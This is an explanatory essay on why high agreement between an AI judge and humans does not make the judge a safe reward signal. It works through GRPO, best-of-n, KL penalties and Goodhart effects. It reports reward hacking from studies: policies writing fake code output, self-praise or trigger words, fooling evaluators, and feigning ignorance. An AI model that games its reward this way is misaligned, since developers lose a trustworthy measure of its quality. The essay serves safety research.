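# Why high offline agreement between an AI judge and humans does not guarantee a safe reward signal under optimization

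## Checking a judge and then training against it

An AI judge is a language model, or a model built from one, that scores or compares the responses of another language model. Developers use judges to grade finished systems and, increasingly, to supply the reward during training, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Before training against a judge, developers usually check it by collecting some responses, asking human raters for verdicts, and counting how often the judge's verdicts match. A high rate of agreement can persuade them to start training, but they measured it only on the collected responses, and training changes the responses the model produces.

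After its initial training on large quantities of text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that it writes responses the reward model scores highly. The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible response, and training shifts those probabilities.

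Human raters cannot keep pace with the training stage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies on about 117,000 prompts with eight responses to each, so one pass through the data requires more than 900,000 verdicts. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against a key, but there is no key for a summary of a long document, open-ended research or a judgement between competing values. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give these as the tasks for which developers want reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the reward. They also think it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next, which would have a weaker model grade a stronger one.

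### Three forms of judge

The oldest form of AI judge is the trained reward model. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses in which a rater preferred one. If response A scores r(A) and response B scores r(B), the training rule takes the probability that a rater prefers A to be 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88 percent. Since this probability depends only on the difference between scores, a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

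A prompted judge needs no special training. Developers give a general-purpose language model some instructions, the user's question and one or two responses, and read off its verdict. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a well-known chat benchmark, which tells the model to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to let the length of the responses or their order affect the decision. (Telling it so does not make it so.)

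The third form is the rubric grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of evaluation criteria for a given prompt. In the version relevant here, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Classifications vary a little, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) counts rubric graders as generative reward models, its term for all judges that write out an assessment before deciding.

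All three produce a number or a preference that training can maximize, and all three are proxies for the response's actual quality, which nobody observes directly.

The usual check takes place on a validation sample, a fixed set of prompts and responses for which verdicts from raters already exist. Three measures of agreement are common:

- The percentage of pairs is the share of comparisons in which the judge and the raters prefer the same response.
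- Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the raters' scores.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between judge and raters with the disagreement that chance would produce, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues, for instance, computed alpha on 738 examples, all written before policy training began. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) writes that teams look at one such global figure and, if it seems decent (a correlation of about 0.5, for example), often assume the judge is safe to optimize against.

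### One training step

A prompt such as "Write a short reply to a customer whose parcel arrived a week late" has no answer key. The policy writes eight different replies, and the judge scores each from 0 to 9. If the scores are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, their average is 6 and their standard deviation is about 1.22.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The reply with 8 points gets an advantage of about +1.63, the two with 7 get +0.82, the two with 6 get zero, and the reply with 4 gets −1.63. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the wording of replies with positive advantages somewhat more probable and the wording of those with negative advantages somewhat less probable, while limiting how much any single step can change. The updated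 policy then replies to the next prompts. Liu and colleagues ran this cycle for up to 1,200 steps.

Adding 2 points to all eight scores would not change the update, because the step uses only the ranking and spacing of the judge's scores for replies to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the scores had ranged from 5.8 to 6.2 with the same relative spacing, the advantages would have been identical, so a judge that scores the replies almost equally still affects the update as much as one that scores them far apart. Lambert notes that some versions of the algorithm omit this division.

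No human takes part in these steps. Suppose the reply with 8 points promises a refund that the company never authorized, and the judge scored it highly for its generous tone. A rater who knew the company's policy would have marked it down, but the update still makes such promises more likely. In the next round, perhaps two of the eight replies contain one.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of the same pressure. The policy generates n responses, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps only the top one. The policy doesn't change. In the example, best-of-8 sends the customer the reply with the unauthorized refund. Raising n increases the pressure because a larger pool contains more good responses and also more responses that the judge gets badly wrong.

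Researchers usually measure how much optimization pressure a judge has been under by how far the responses have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. To compute it, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is after training than before, and average this over the responses the trained policy writes. A response whose probability rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 enters the average as the logarithm of 20, about 3. If training changed nothing, the divergence is zero. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.2 for n = 8 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

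Developers can also keep a frozen copy of the starting policy and subtract from the judge's score a penalty proportional to the trained policy's KL divergence from that copy. An unusual response then earns a higher reward only if its extra score outweighs the penalty for departing from what the starting policy would have written. This safeguard is common but not universal. Lambert reports that many developers who train models for reasoning have switched the penalty off, and Liu and colleagues left it out by default because they saw no gain from it.

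### A stand-in for human judgement

To find out whether a judge stays reliable when a model is trained against it, one would ideally plot the judge's average score and the true quality of the same responses over the course of training. Training already produces the judge's scores, but measuring true quality would require many fresh human ratings at every stage, because the differences are often small.

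Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided the expense of human raters by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in their place, and most later experiments have copied this approach. This reference evaluator labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train much smaller judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small judges only and scored the results with the reference evaluator. Since the reference evaluator defines quality in this setup, any gap between its scores and the judge's is the judge's error. Typically, the reference score rises at first and later falls while the judge's score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes that pattern as its starting point.

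Liu and colleagues used the same setup with newer models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was the reference evaluator, and they trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key as the reference instead. Their policy solved competition-style mathematics problems, a weaker language model judged the solutions to set the reward, and the key was used only to measure correctness. Without countermeasures, the judge's reward rose as the share of correct answers fell.

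The design measures the gap between the judge and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Human raters also make mistakes. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reference evaluator may also share errors with the judge, since both are language models with similar training, and neither curve shows a mistake that both make. In the study by Liu and colleagues, some policies learned to write responses that fooled gpt-oss-120b itself. An answer key is much harder to fool, but it checks only the final answer and exists only for tasks that don't strictly need a judge. A fall in the reference score is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a steady score is weaker evidence that all is well.

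### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case against relying on an agreement figure alone is short.

1. An agreement figure is an average over a fixed sample of responses.
2. However high the figure, the judge and the raters still disagree about some responses.
3. Training against the judge changes which responses occur, and how often.
4. The change favours responses that the judge scores highly, and these include the ones it overrates.
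5. Therefore the average need not hold for the responses of the trained policy.

A judge's agreement rate is an average weighted by how often each kind of response appears, so it can fall even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the judge is always wrong about one kind of response. If that kind makes up 1 percent of the validation sample, the error lowers agreement by one percentage point. If the trained policy writes that kind of response half the time, the same error lowers agreement by fifty percentage points.

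The problem is worse for responses outside the sample. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, which here means the policy before training. The two rewards can therefore differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy shows rarely or never. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adds that the correlation places no constraint on the true reward for behaviour the base policy never shows. Training can lead the policy to such behaviour. According to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimization moves a policy towards responses that were scarce in the judge's training data, where surface features can dominate the score. The survey treats this as a case of Goodhart's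 law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

Even a very small remaining disagreement between the judge and humans can matter. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or admit ignorance. Across 750 training questions, one judge wrongly rejected eleven correct answers about the capitals of former states. When tested on questions it had never seen, the model trained with that judge declined to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had known. The judge caused this damage by underrating good answers, so a judge can do harm without overrating bad ones.

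Training against a validated judge can still succeed, although high agreement with humans does not guarantee it. The policy may raise its score mostly by writing better responses, the judge's errors may be on responses the policy never produces, or the developer may stop training before performance declines. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy's accuracy began slightly below the judge's, which was about 67 percent, and rose to about 73 percent before declining, so training against an imperfect judge improved the policy for a while.

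A judge alone probably can't provide a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is "unhackable" only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. Their own result has weaker requirements. If a judge correlates with true quality over the starting policy's behaviour, and training includes a sufficient penalty for leaving that behaviour, they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true quality. The penalty in their theorem uses chi-squared divergence rather than KL, and so penalises large increases in the probability of rare behaviour more heavily. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. In this theory, agreement is therefore useful if it holds for the starting policy's own responses and something keeps the trained policy close to them.

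## What an agreement percentage leaves out

An agreement percentage measures how often a judge makes mistakes, but not what kind. Two judges that each match human raters on 90 percent of pairs can make quite different mistakes on the rest, and training can succeed with one and fail with the other. The percentage doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern, which responses they affect, whether the judge rewards bad responses or rejects good ones, or how far apart its scores are.

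### Two judges at 90 percent

Suppose Judge A agrees with the raters on 90 percent of pairs and reverses their preference on the other 10 percent, chosen at random. Judge B always picks the response with an unsupported confident claim when exactly one response in the pair contains one, and it agrees with the raters on every other pair. Such a claim makes a response slightly worse.

Judge B's preference is plausible. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to responses with phrases about how certain the writer was, especially phrases that expressed doubt.

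If 11 percent of the starting policy's responses contain a confident claim, the chance that exactly one response in a random pair contains one is 2 × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 20 percent. The claim lowers quality so slightly that either response in such a pair is about equally likely to be better, and Judge B gets about half of these pairs wrong. It therefore errs on about 10 percent of all pairs, and its agreement is about 90 percent, the same as Judge A's.

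Suppose each response's reward is the share of the policy's other responses to the same prompt that it beats. Under Judge A, a response that raters would prefer in 70 percent of comparisons wins 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 percent of them, and one they would prefer in 30 percent wins 34 percent. The gap narrows from 40 points to 32, but the better response still earns more on average, so training still favours it.

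Under Judge B, a response with the claim beats every response without it and, on average, half of the others that have it. At the start of training, responses with the claim therefore win an average of 94.5 percent of their comparisons, and responses without it win 44.5 percent. Even the worst response with the claim wins 89 percent, the same as the best response without it. Training therefore makes the claim more common, and the average lead stays at 50 percentage points as the claim spreads.

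| Responses with the claim | Pairs where only one has it | Agreement with raters | Average wins with the claim | Average wins without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 20% | 90% | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 89% | 20% | 90% | 55.5% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | none left |

Agreement on the policy's own pairs falls and then recovers. A developer who repeated the check when 89 percent of responses had the claim would get the original figure again. Once every response has the claim, no pair differs on it, so Judge B agrees with the raters every time, even though each response is worse than it would be without the claim. Comparing two such responses can't reveal a fault they share, so raters would have to compare the new responses with the starting policy's.

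Judge A's errors are random and Judge B's are systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is really good, and systematic if it also depends on anything else about the prompt or response. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones, because no feature of a response brings on a random error.

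Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system similar to Judge B. One language model scored responses against a rubric, and a second added a fixed bonus whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific layout. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, rewarding one feature at a time. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began after 68 to 478 training steps. On the health benchmark, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

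The other two settings, blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the special layout in the health answers, produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote them too rarely to discover the bonus before training ended. A judge can thus have a systematic error that the policy never learns to exploit in a given training run.

### False credit and false rejection

A judge that passes or fails each response can make two kinds of error. It gives false credit when it passes a response that the raters reject, and it makes a false rejection when it fails a response that they approve. Most papers call these false positives and false negatives. An agreement percentage combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many of each the judge made.

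Two judges can have the same agreement percentage but make different errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are correct. A lenient judge accepts all 200 and also 100 wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts only 100 of the correct answers and no wrong ones. Both are right on 900 answers, but a third of the lenient judge's rewards go to wrong answers, while the strict judge leaves half of the correct answers unrewarded. The percentage also depends on how common correct answers are. If only 50 of the 1,000 were correct, a judge that rejected everything would agree 95 percent of the time, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

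When a judge's errors are systematic, their direction matters a great deal. A policy can raise its reward by writing more of whatever earns false credit, but it can often get around a false rejection by writing a correct answer another way. Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 by building them into an exact checker. In one run, the checker rejected every answer written in English, right or wrong, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

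False credit did more damage. The checker approved any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its responses with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy began writing imitation code followed by made-up output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent with the exact checker.

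False rejection can be unsafe because the policy may have no good way to avoid it. If a checker fails every answer in some subject, the policy gets no signal there and cannot improve. The policy may also learn a bad behavior to avoid rejection, as when Yue and Vance's model learned to say it didn't know capitals that it knew.

### Where the errors fall

Judges can also make the same kind of error on different responses. In another run, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers within a set range on either side of the right one. Accuracy rose, then levelled off lower than usual. They then halved the range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers, so its initial error rate was lower, but the policies trained with it were worse, especially OLMo3-7B. This is probably because one-sided errors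 steadily push the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

Some of a judge's errors hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed mathematically which responses gain probability during training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If two poor responses both score below the policy's average, training generally makes both rarer, so ranking them in the wrong order makes little difference. An error about a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, because each response influences the update in proportion to its probability.

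The proof that sufficiently rare responses can be ignored covers a fixed amount of training. The probability below which a response is safe to ignore shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is too rare to matter at first can matter later. The proof therefore does not rule out the worry that a judge's errors on unfamiliar responses are the dangerous ones.

Shang and colleagues also prove that an error in the reward can help training. In one of their simulations, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and every other response −1, and the mediocre response started out much more likely than the best. Trained on the true rewards, the policy put nearly all its probability on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the reward wrongly gave that response −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The mathematics describes a simplified policy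 that chooses among a fixed set of responses to one prompt, but they used it to design an accuracy measure that ignores harmless misrankings. In experiments with real language models, this measure usually predicted training results somewhat better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

An average can also hide a cluster of errors. Programming tasks often come with unit tests, short checks that run a program on a few inputs, and a faulty program can pass if the tests miss its fault. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined policies trained on such incomplete tests and found that the share of reward going to false credit did not grow. This is evidence that naturally occurring errors, unlike planted ones, can stay limited. But close to half of the false credit went to programs with genuine bugs, mostly on a subset of tasks that developers could have identified beforehand by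 inspection.

### How far apart the scores are

When a judge outputs scores, pairwise agreement depends only on which response scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. Training also uses the size of the lead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the consequences of this difference.

They define reward variance as the variance of the judge's scores across the responses the policy is likely to write for a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. The scores of the eight replies about the late parcel have a variance of 1.5. Dividing those scores by ten would leave the ranking of every pair unchanged but reduce the variance to 0.015.

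Their first main theorem sets a minimum on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, whether measured by the judge's scores or by true quality. This minimum grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A hundredfold drop in variance, as in the parcel example, therefore makes the minimum between four and five times as long. When likely responses score nearly alike, small changes to the policy barely change its average reward, so the training algorithm has almost no gradient to follow.

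The second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a judge that ranks every pair correctly but improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves it quickly. The inaccurate judge does this by scoring one good response far above all the others, whose order it gets wrong. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the policy, and a third theorem shows that the judge that works better for one starting policy can work worse for another.

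To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the reference evaluator. Five of their judges correctly ranked 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the starting policy's responses, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made a sixth judge by compressing the reference evaluator's scores, without changing their order, until the variance was 0.11. This judge ranked every pair correctly, but the reference score rose much more slowly under it than under less accurate judges. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect judges raised the reference score more than training directly on the reference evaluator, whose variance was only 0.26. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in reference score.

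High variance doesn't make up for poor ranking. Razin and colleagues also trained policies of up to 3 billion parameters with publicly available reward models of up to 8 billion. One reward model produced the highest variance for every policy, and its scores rose the most. But it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise correspondingly.

Slow learning of this kind is a different failure from reward hacking. More training helps when a judge ranks perfectly but with tiny score gaps, because the policy is still moving in the right direction, whereas with Judge B it spreads the fault further. The two failures traded off in the main experiment. The imperfect judges with high variance were ahead early on, but over a longer run the reference score under such judges levelled off sooner and could decline. Small gaps do no harm in best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly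 accurate judge is always the best choice.

The training algorithm matters too. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, which would cancel a uniform compression of those scores. Razin and colleagues mainly used an algorithm without this division.

### When random error does harm

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that errors without a pattern are harmless. It models GRPO with a judge that passes or fails each response, and finds that the outcome depends on J, the share of good responses that pass minus the share of bad responses that pass. If J is above zero, bad responses disappear. If it equals zero, the policy drifts, and if it is below zero, bad responses come to dominate. As long as J is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. A pass/fail judge that reversed 10 percent of its verdicts at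 random, as Judge A does with pairs, would have a J of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When Rad and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks with added noise, its performance improved or declined according to the sign of J, as predicted.

But the model assumes that training runs indefinitely, and real runs end. According to Gupta and Joshi, randomly reversing rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the language model, in one study with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty. In another, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

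How errors are grouped matters even when the error rate is the same. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. When they reversed all the verdicts in a randomly chosen 20 percent of groups of responses, the average score stayed within about a point of the 89 percent reached without noise. Reversing every verdict in a group exactly reverses that group's update, and the updates from unaffected groups outweigh it. When they reversed the verdicts on 10 percent of individual responses, the best score fell from 90 to about 86 percent, though this result comes from only two runs. These errors change the ranking within a group, so the damaged updates don't simply cancel out.

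A positive average J is also not enough. A judge could be right on 97 percent of verdicts for nine tenths of the prompts and 27 percent for the remaining tenth, giving 90 percent agreement overall. J could well be negative on that last tenth, and training would then favour the worse responses there. These errors are systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition, since they depend on the prompt, but a developer who sees only the overall percentage cannot tell them from random ones.

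Some reports that training tolerates noise relied on faulty data. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked training data that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong and found correct answers in it. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers did 8–10 percent worse at mathematics than one trained on clean data. The wrong answers were a model's own mistakes, so a policy was far more likely to produce them, and be rewarded for it, than to produce wrong answers chosen at random.

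Real judges' errors aren't random. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 87 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70 percent and then fell to 65 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90 percent of the correct results, but a larger share of the small judge's approvals were wrong. They ran each judge only once.

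Patterned errors can be less harmful than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small vision-language model misjudged about 46 percent of comparisons between attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart. An agent trained on its preferences still learned the task, while an agent trained with random errors at the same rate failed completely. Random errors at that rate leave only about 8 percent of the signal, but the reward learned from the vision-language model's preferences still encouraged the right behaviour in most situations.

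## Why optimization picks out the judge's mistakes

Judge A, whose errors were random, was much safer to train against than the other judge. But choosing the responses a judge scores highest also means choosing the ones it overrates, even if its errors are random. A small model shows how large this effect is and that it can't lower quality by itself. Quality falls only when the judge makes a more specific kind of mistake, which can be so rare that it hardly changes the agreement figure.

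### Quality plus error

The judge's score for a response can be written as J = U + E, where U is the response's true quality and E is the judge's error. Suppose that, across the starting policy's responses, U and E are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. U has a variance of 1 and E a variance of 0.25, so a typical error is half as large as a typical difference in quality. Because U and E are independent, their variances add, so J has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.118.

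This is a good judge by the usual measures. The correlation between J and U is 1/√1.25 = 0.894. For two normal quantities with correlation ρ, the chance that they rank a random pair of responses the same way is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Here arcsin(0.894) is 1.107, so J and U agree on about 85 percent of pairs (0.5 + 0.352).

Suppose we take 16 responses and keep the one with the highest J. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.766 × 1.118 = 1.97. Gao and colleagues prove a formula that, in this case, gives the expected quality of a response with score J as J × Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(E)), or 0.8 × J. The winner's average score of 1.97 therefore consists of 1.58 of quality and 0.39 of error.

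The judge's errors average zero over all responses but 0.39 over the winners. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. Even if the bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated the item's value and so overpays.

Still, the winner is much better than an average response, and its average quality keeps rising with more selection. With best-of-1,000, the winner's average score is 3.62, of which 2.90 is quality and 0.72 is error. A perfect judge would have picked a response with an average quality of 3.24. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent normal error were the only problem in their experiments, the reference score would have risen whenever the judge's score did. It fell, so independent normal error can't have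 been the only problem.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same simple model to predict how much of a judge's score should reflect real quality at each level of agreement, and then checked the prediction. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing different shares of the labels, and used each in turn as the reference evaluator for the other nine. The reference's scores hardly fell as n increased when it had been trained on unreversed labels, but they fell noticeably under nearly every judge when it had been trained with 15 percent of the labels reversed, even when agreement was similar. The simple model describes the first case well but not the second.

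### One response in a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the starting policy's responses has a flaw that makes the judge overrate it. The judge gives such a response J = 5, higher than almost any ordinary response, but its true quality is U = −3, lower than almost all of them. The other 999 are unchanged.

About 0.2 percent of random pairs contain a flawed response. The judge used to get 85 percent of those pairs right and now gets nearly all of them wrong, so overall agreement drops by 0.17 percentage points, from 85.2 to 85.1 percent. A developer couldn't see such a drop. In a validation sample of 500 pairs, chance alone moves the agreement figure by about 1.6 points in either direction, and there is a 37 percent probability that none of the 1,000 responses has the flaw. (Correlation is more sensitive because it takes the size of an error into account. It would fall from 0.894 to 0.868,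 if the sample contained the flaw in its true proportion.)

Best-of-16 has a 1 − 0.999^16 = 1.6 percent chance of including a flawed response, and the judge picks it nearly every time it appears. Average quality falls only from 1.58 to 1.51. Quality peaks at about 1.8 when n is around 65. With best-of-1,000, the chance of including a flawed response is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent, and average quality is about −0.8, which is worse than picking a response at random. The judge's average score rises over this whole range.

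A judge with the opposite flaw has the same agreement but does almost no harm. If one response in 1,000 is excellent (U = 3) but the judge scores it very low (J = −5), agreement again drops by 0.17 points. But best-of-1,000 never picks that response, and average quality stays at 2.90. The harm differs because selection favors responses that the judge overrates over those it underrates.

Khalaf and colleagues created a similar situation with real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small language model, scored them with a reward model, and defined true quality as equal to that score except among the top-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. Under best-of-n, true quality first improved and then dropped as n increased. They also tested confining the disagreement to the top 5 percent of responses, a group that contains both responses in only one random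 pair in 400. Even then, from about n = 50, a softer selection rule that sometimes passes over the top-scoring response achieved about 10 percent higher quality than always taking the top one.

### The same flaw in training

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as common as it was under the starting policy, but training has no such limit. To see how training affects the flaw, suppose the developer trains the policy to maximize its average judge score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

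At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. This means that J − β × log(new probability/old probability) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × exp(J/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call this exponential tilting. Each response's probability grows exponentially with its score, and a smaller β makes the growth steeper. Nobody can compute this policy exactly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response, but it is what training with a KL penalty aims at.

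When β = 1, exp(J) averages e^0.625 = 1.868 for normal scores with a variance of 1.25, so the ordinary responses have a total weight of 0.999 × 1.868 = 1.866. The flawed ones have a total weight of 0.001 × e^5 = 0.148. Flawed responses therefore make up 0.148/(1.866 + 0.148), or 7.4 percent, of the new policy's responses. Tilting also raises the ordinary responses' average score from 0 to 1.25/β and their average quality from 0 to 1/β, so the policy's average quality is 0.9263 × 1 + 0.0737 × (−3) = 0.71. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

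| Policy | Flaw's share | Average judge score | Average quality | Average quality if no flaw existed | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| β = 2 | 1.0% | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| β = 1 | 7.4% | 1.53 | 0.71 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| β = 0.5 | 64% | 4.11 | −1.22 | 2.00 | −0.74 |

Halving the penalty β from 2 to 1 helps, although the flaw cancels nearly a third of what the policy should have gained. Halving it again to 0.5 more than doubles the judge's average score, which looks like the best result so far on a training dashboard, but most of the responses are now among the worst the starting policy could write. The KL divergence at β = 0.5 is about 4.7. Best-of-300 has about the same divergence but would return a flawed response only 26 percent of the time. Tilting reaches the highest judge score possible for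 a given divergence, and here it does so by producing the flaw more often.

The last column shows why quality rises and then falls. As the developer lowers β, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance (correlation before scaling) between score and quality over the policy's current responses. Quality improves while higher scores go with higher quality among those responses, and it peaks when the covariance reaches zero, at a β just above 1 in this example. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for their softer version of best-of-n. The validation sample measured the relationship between score and quality at the start, when it was strong. It gives a developer little idea of how quickly the relationship will weaken, because that depends on a kind of response that appears about once in a sample of 1,000, and often not at all.

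A bad response can take over even with a smaller lead in score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two are common, with probabilities of 0.49 each, true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and judge scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 0.02, an acceptability of 0.4 and a score of 0.64. Score and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under these probabilities, and the judge scores the bad response only 0.02 above the best one. The tilting formula with β = 0.04 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.86, mostly by discarding the mediocre response. With β = 0.002, the bad response gets almost all the probability and the average falls to 0.40. With a lead this small, the collapse happens only when the penalty is very weak.

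Taken literally, the normal model implies that quality would recover under strong enough optimization. About four ordinary responses in a million score above 5, and they really are excellent. With β below about 0.15, or n in the hundreds of thousands, these would start to displace the responses that exploit the flaw. I would not count on this in practice, since it requires that the starting policy can write responses of almost any quality and that the judge has no second flaw with a still higher score.

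Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as optimization increases: it can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. Quality changes direction at most once in each case, but it would change direction twice in the worked example, so the list is incomplete.

### Kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail once someone optimizes for it, and the steps above correspond to different ones.

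The 0.39 points of error in the best-of-16 winner are an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an inexact measure always selects partly for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic Goodhart effect and an unavoidable one.

The rare flaw is extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches cases so unusual that the familiar relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship actually changes in those cases, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Sometimes the measure was only ever an approximation that worked on the cases people had looked at. Gao and colleagues give an example of the second kind. If longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimization will then produce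 answers far longer than any in the data. They expect that extremal effects caused most of the decline in their experiments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart occurs when optimization changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the judge rewards length. Best-of-n picks long answers from those the starting policy already writes, and these will tend to be informative. Training can instead teach the policy to pad its answers, which makes them longer but no more informative. The tilting formula only reweights existing responses, so it understates this danger.

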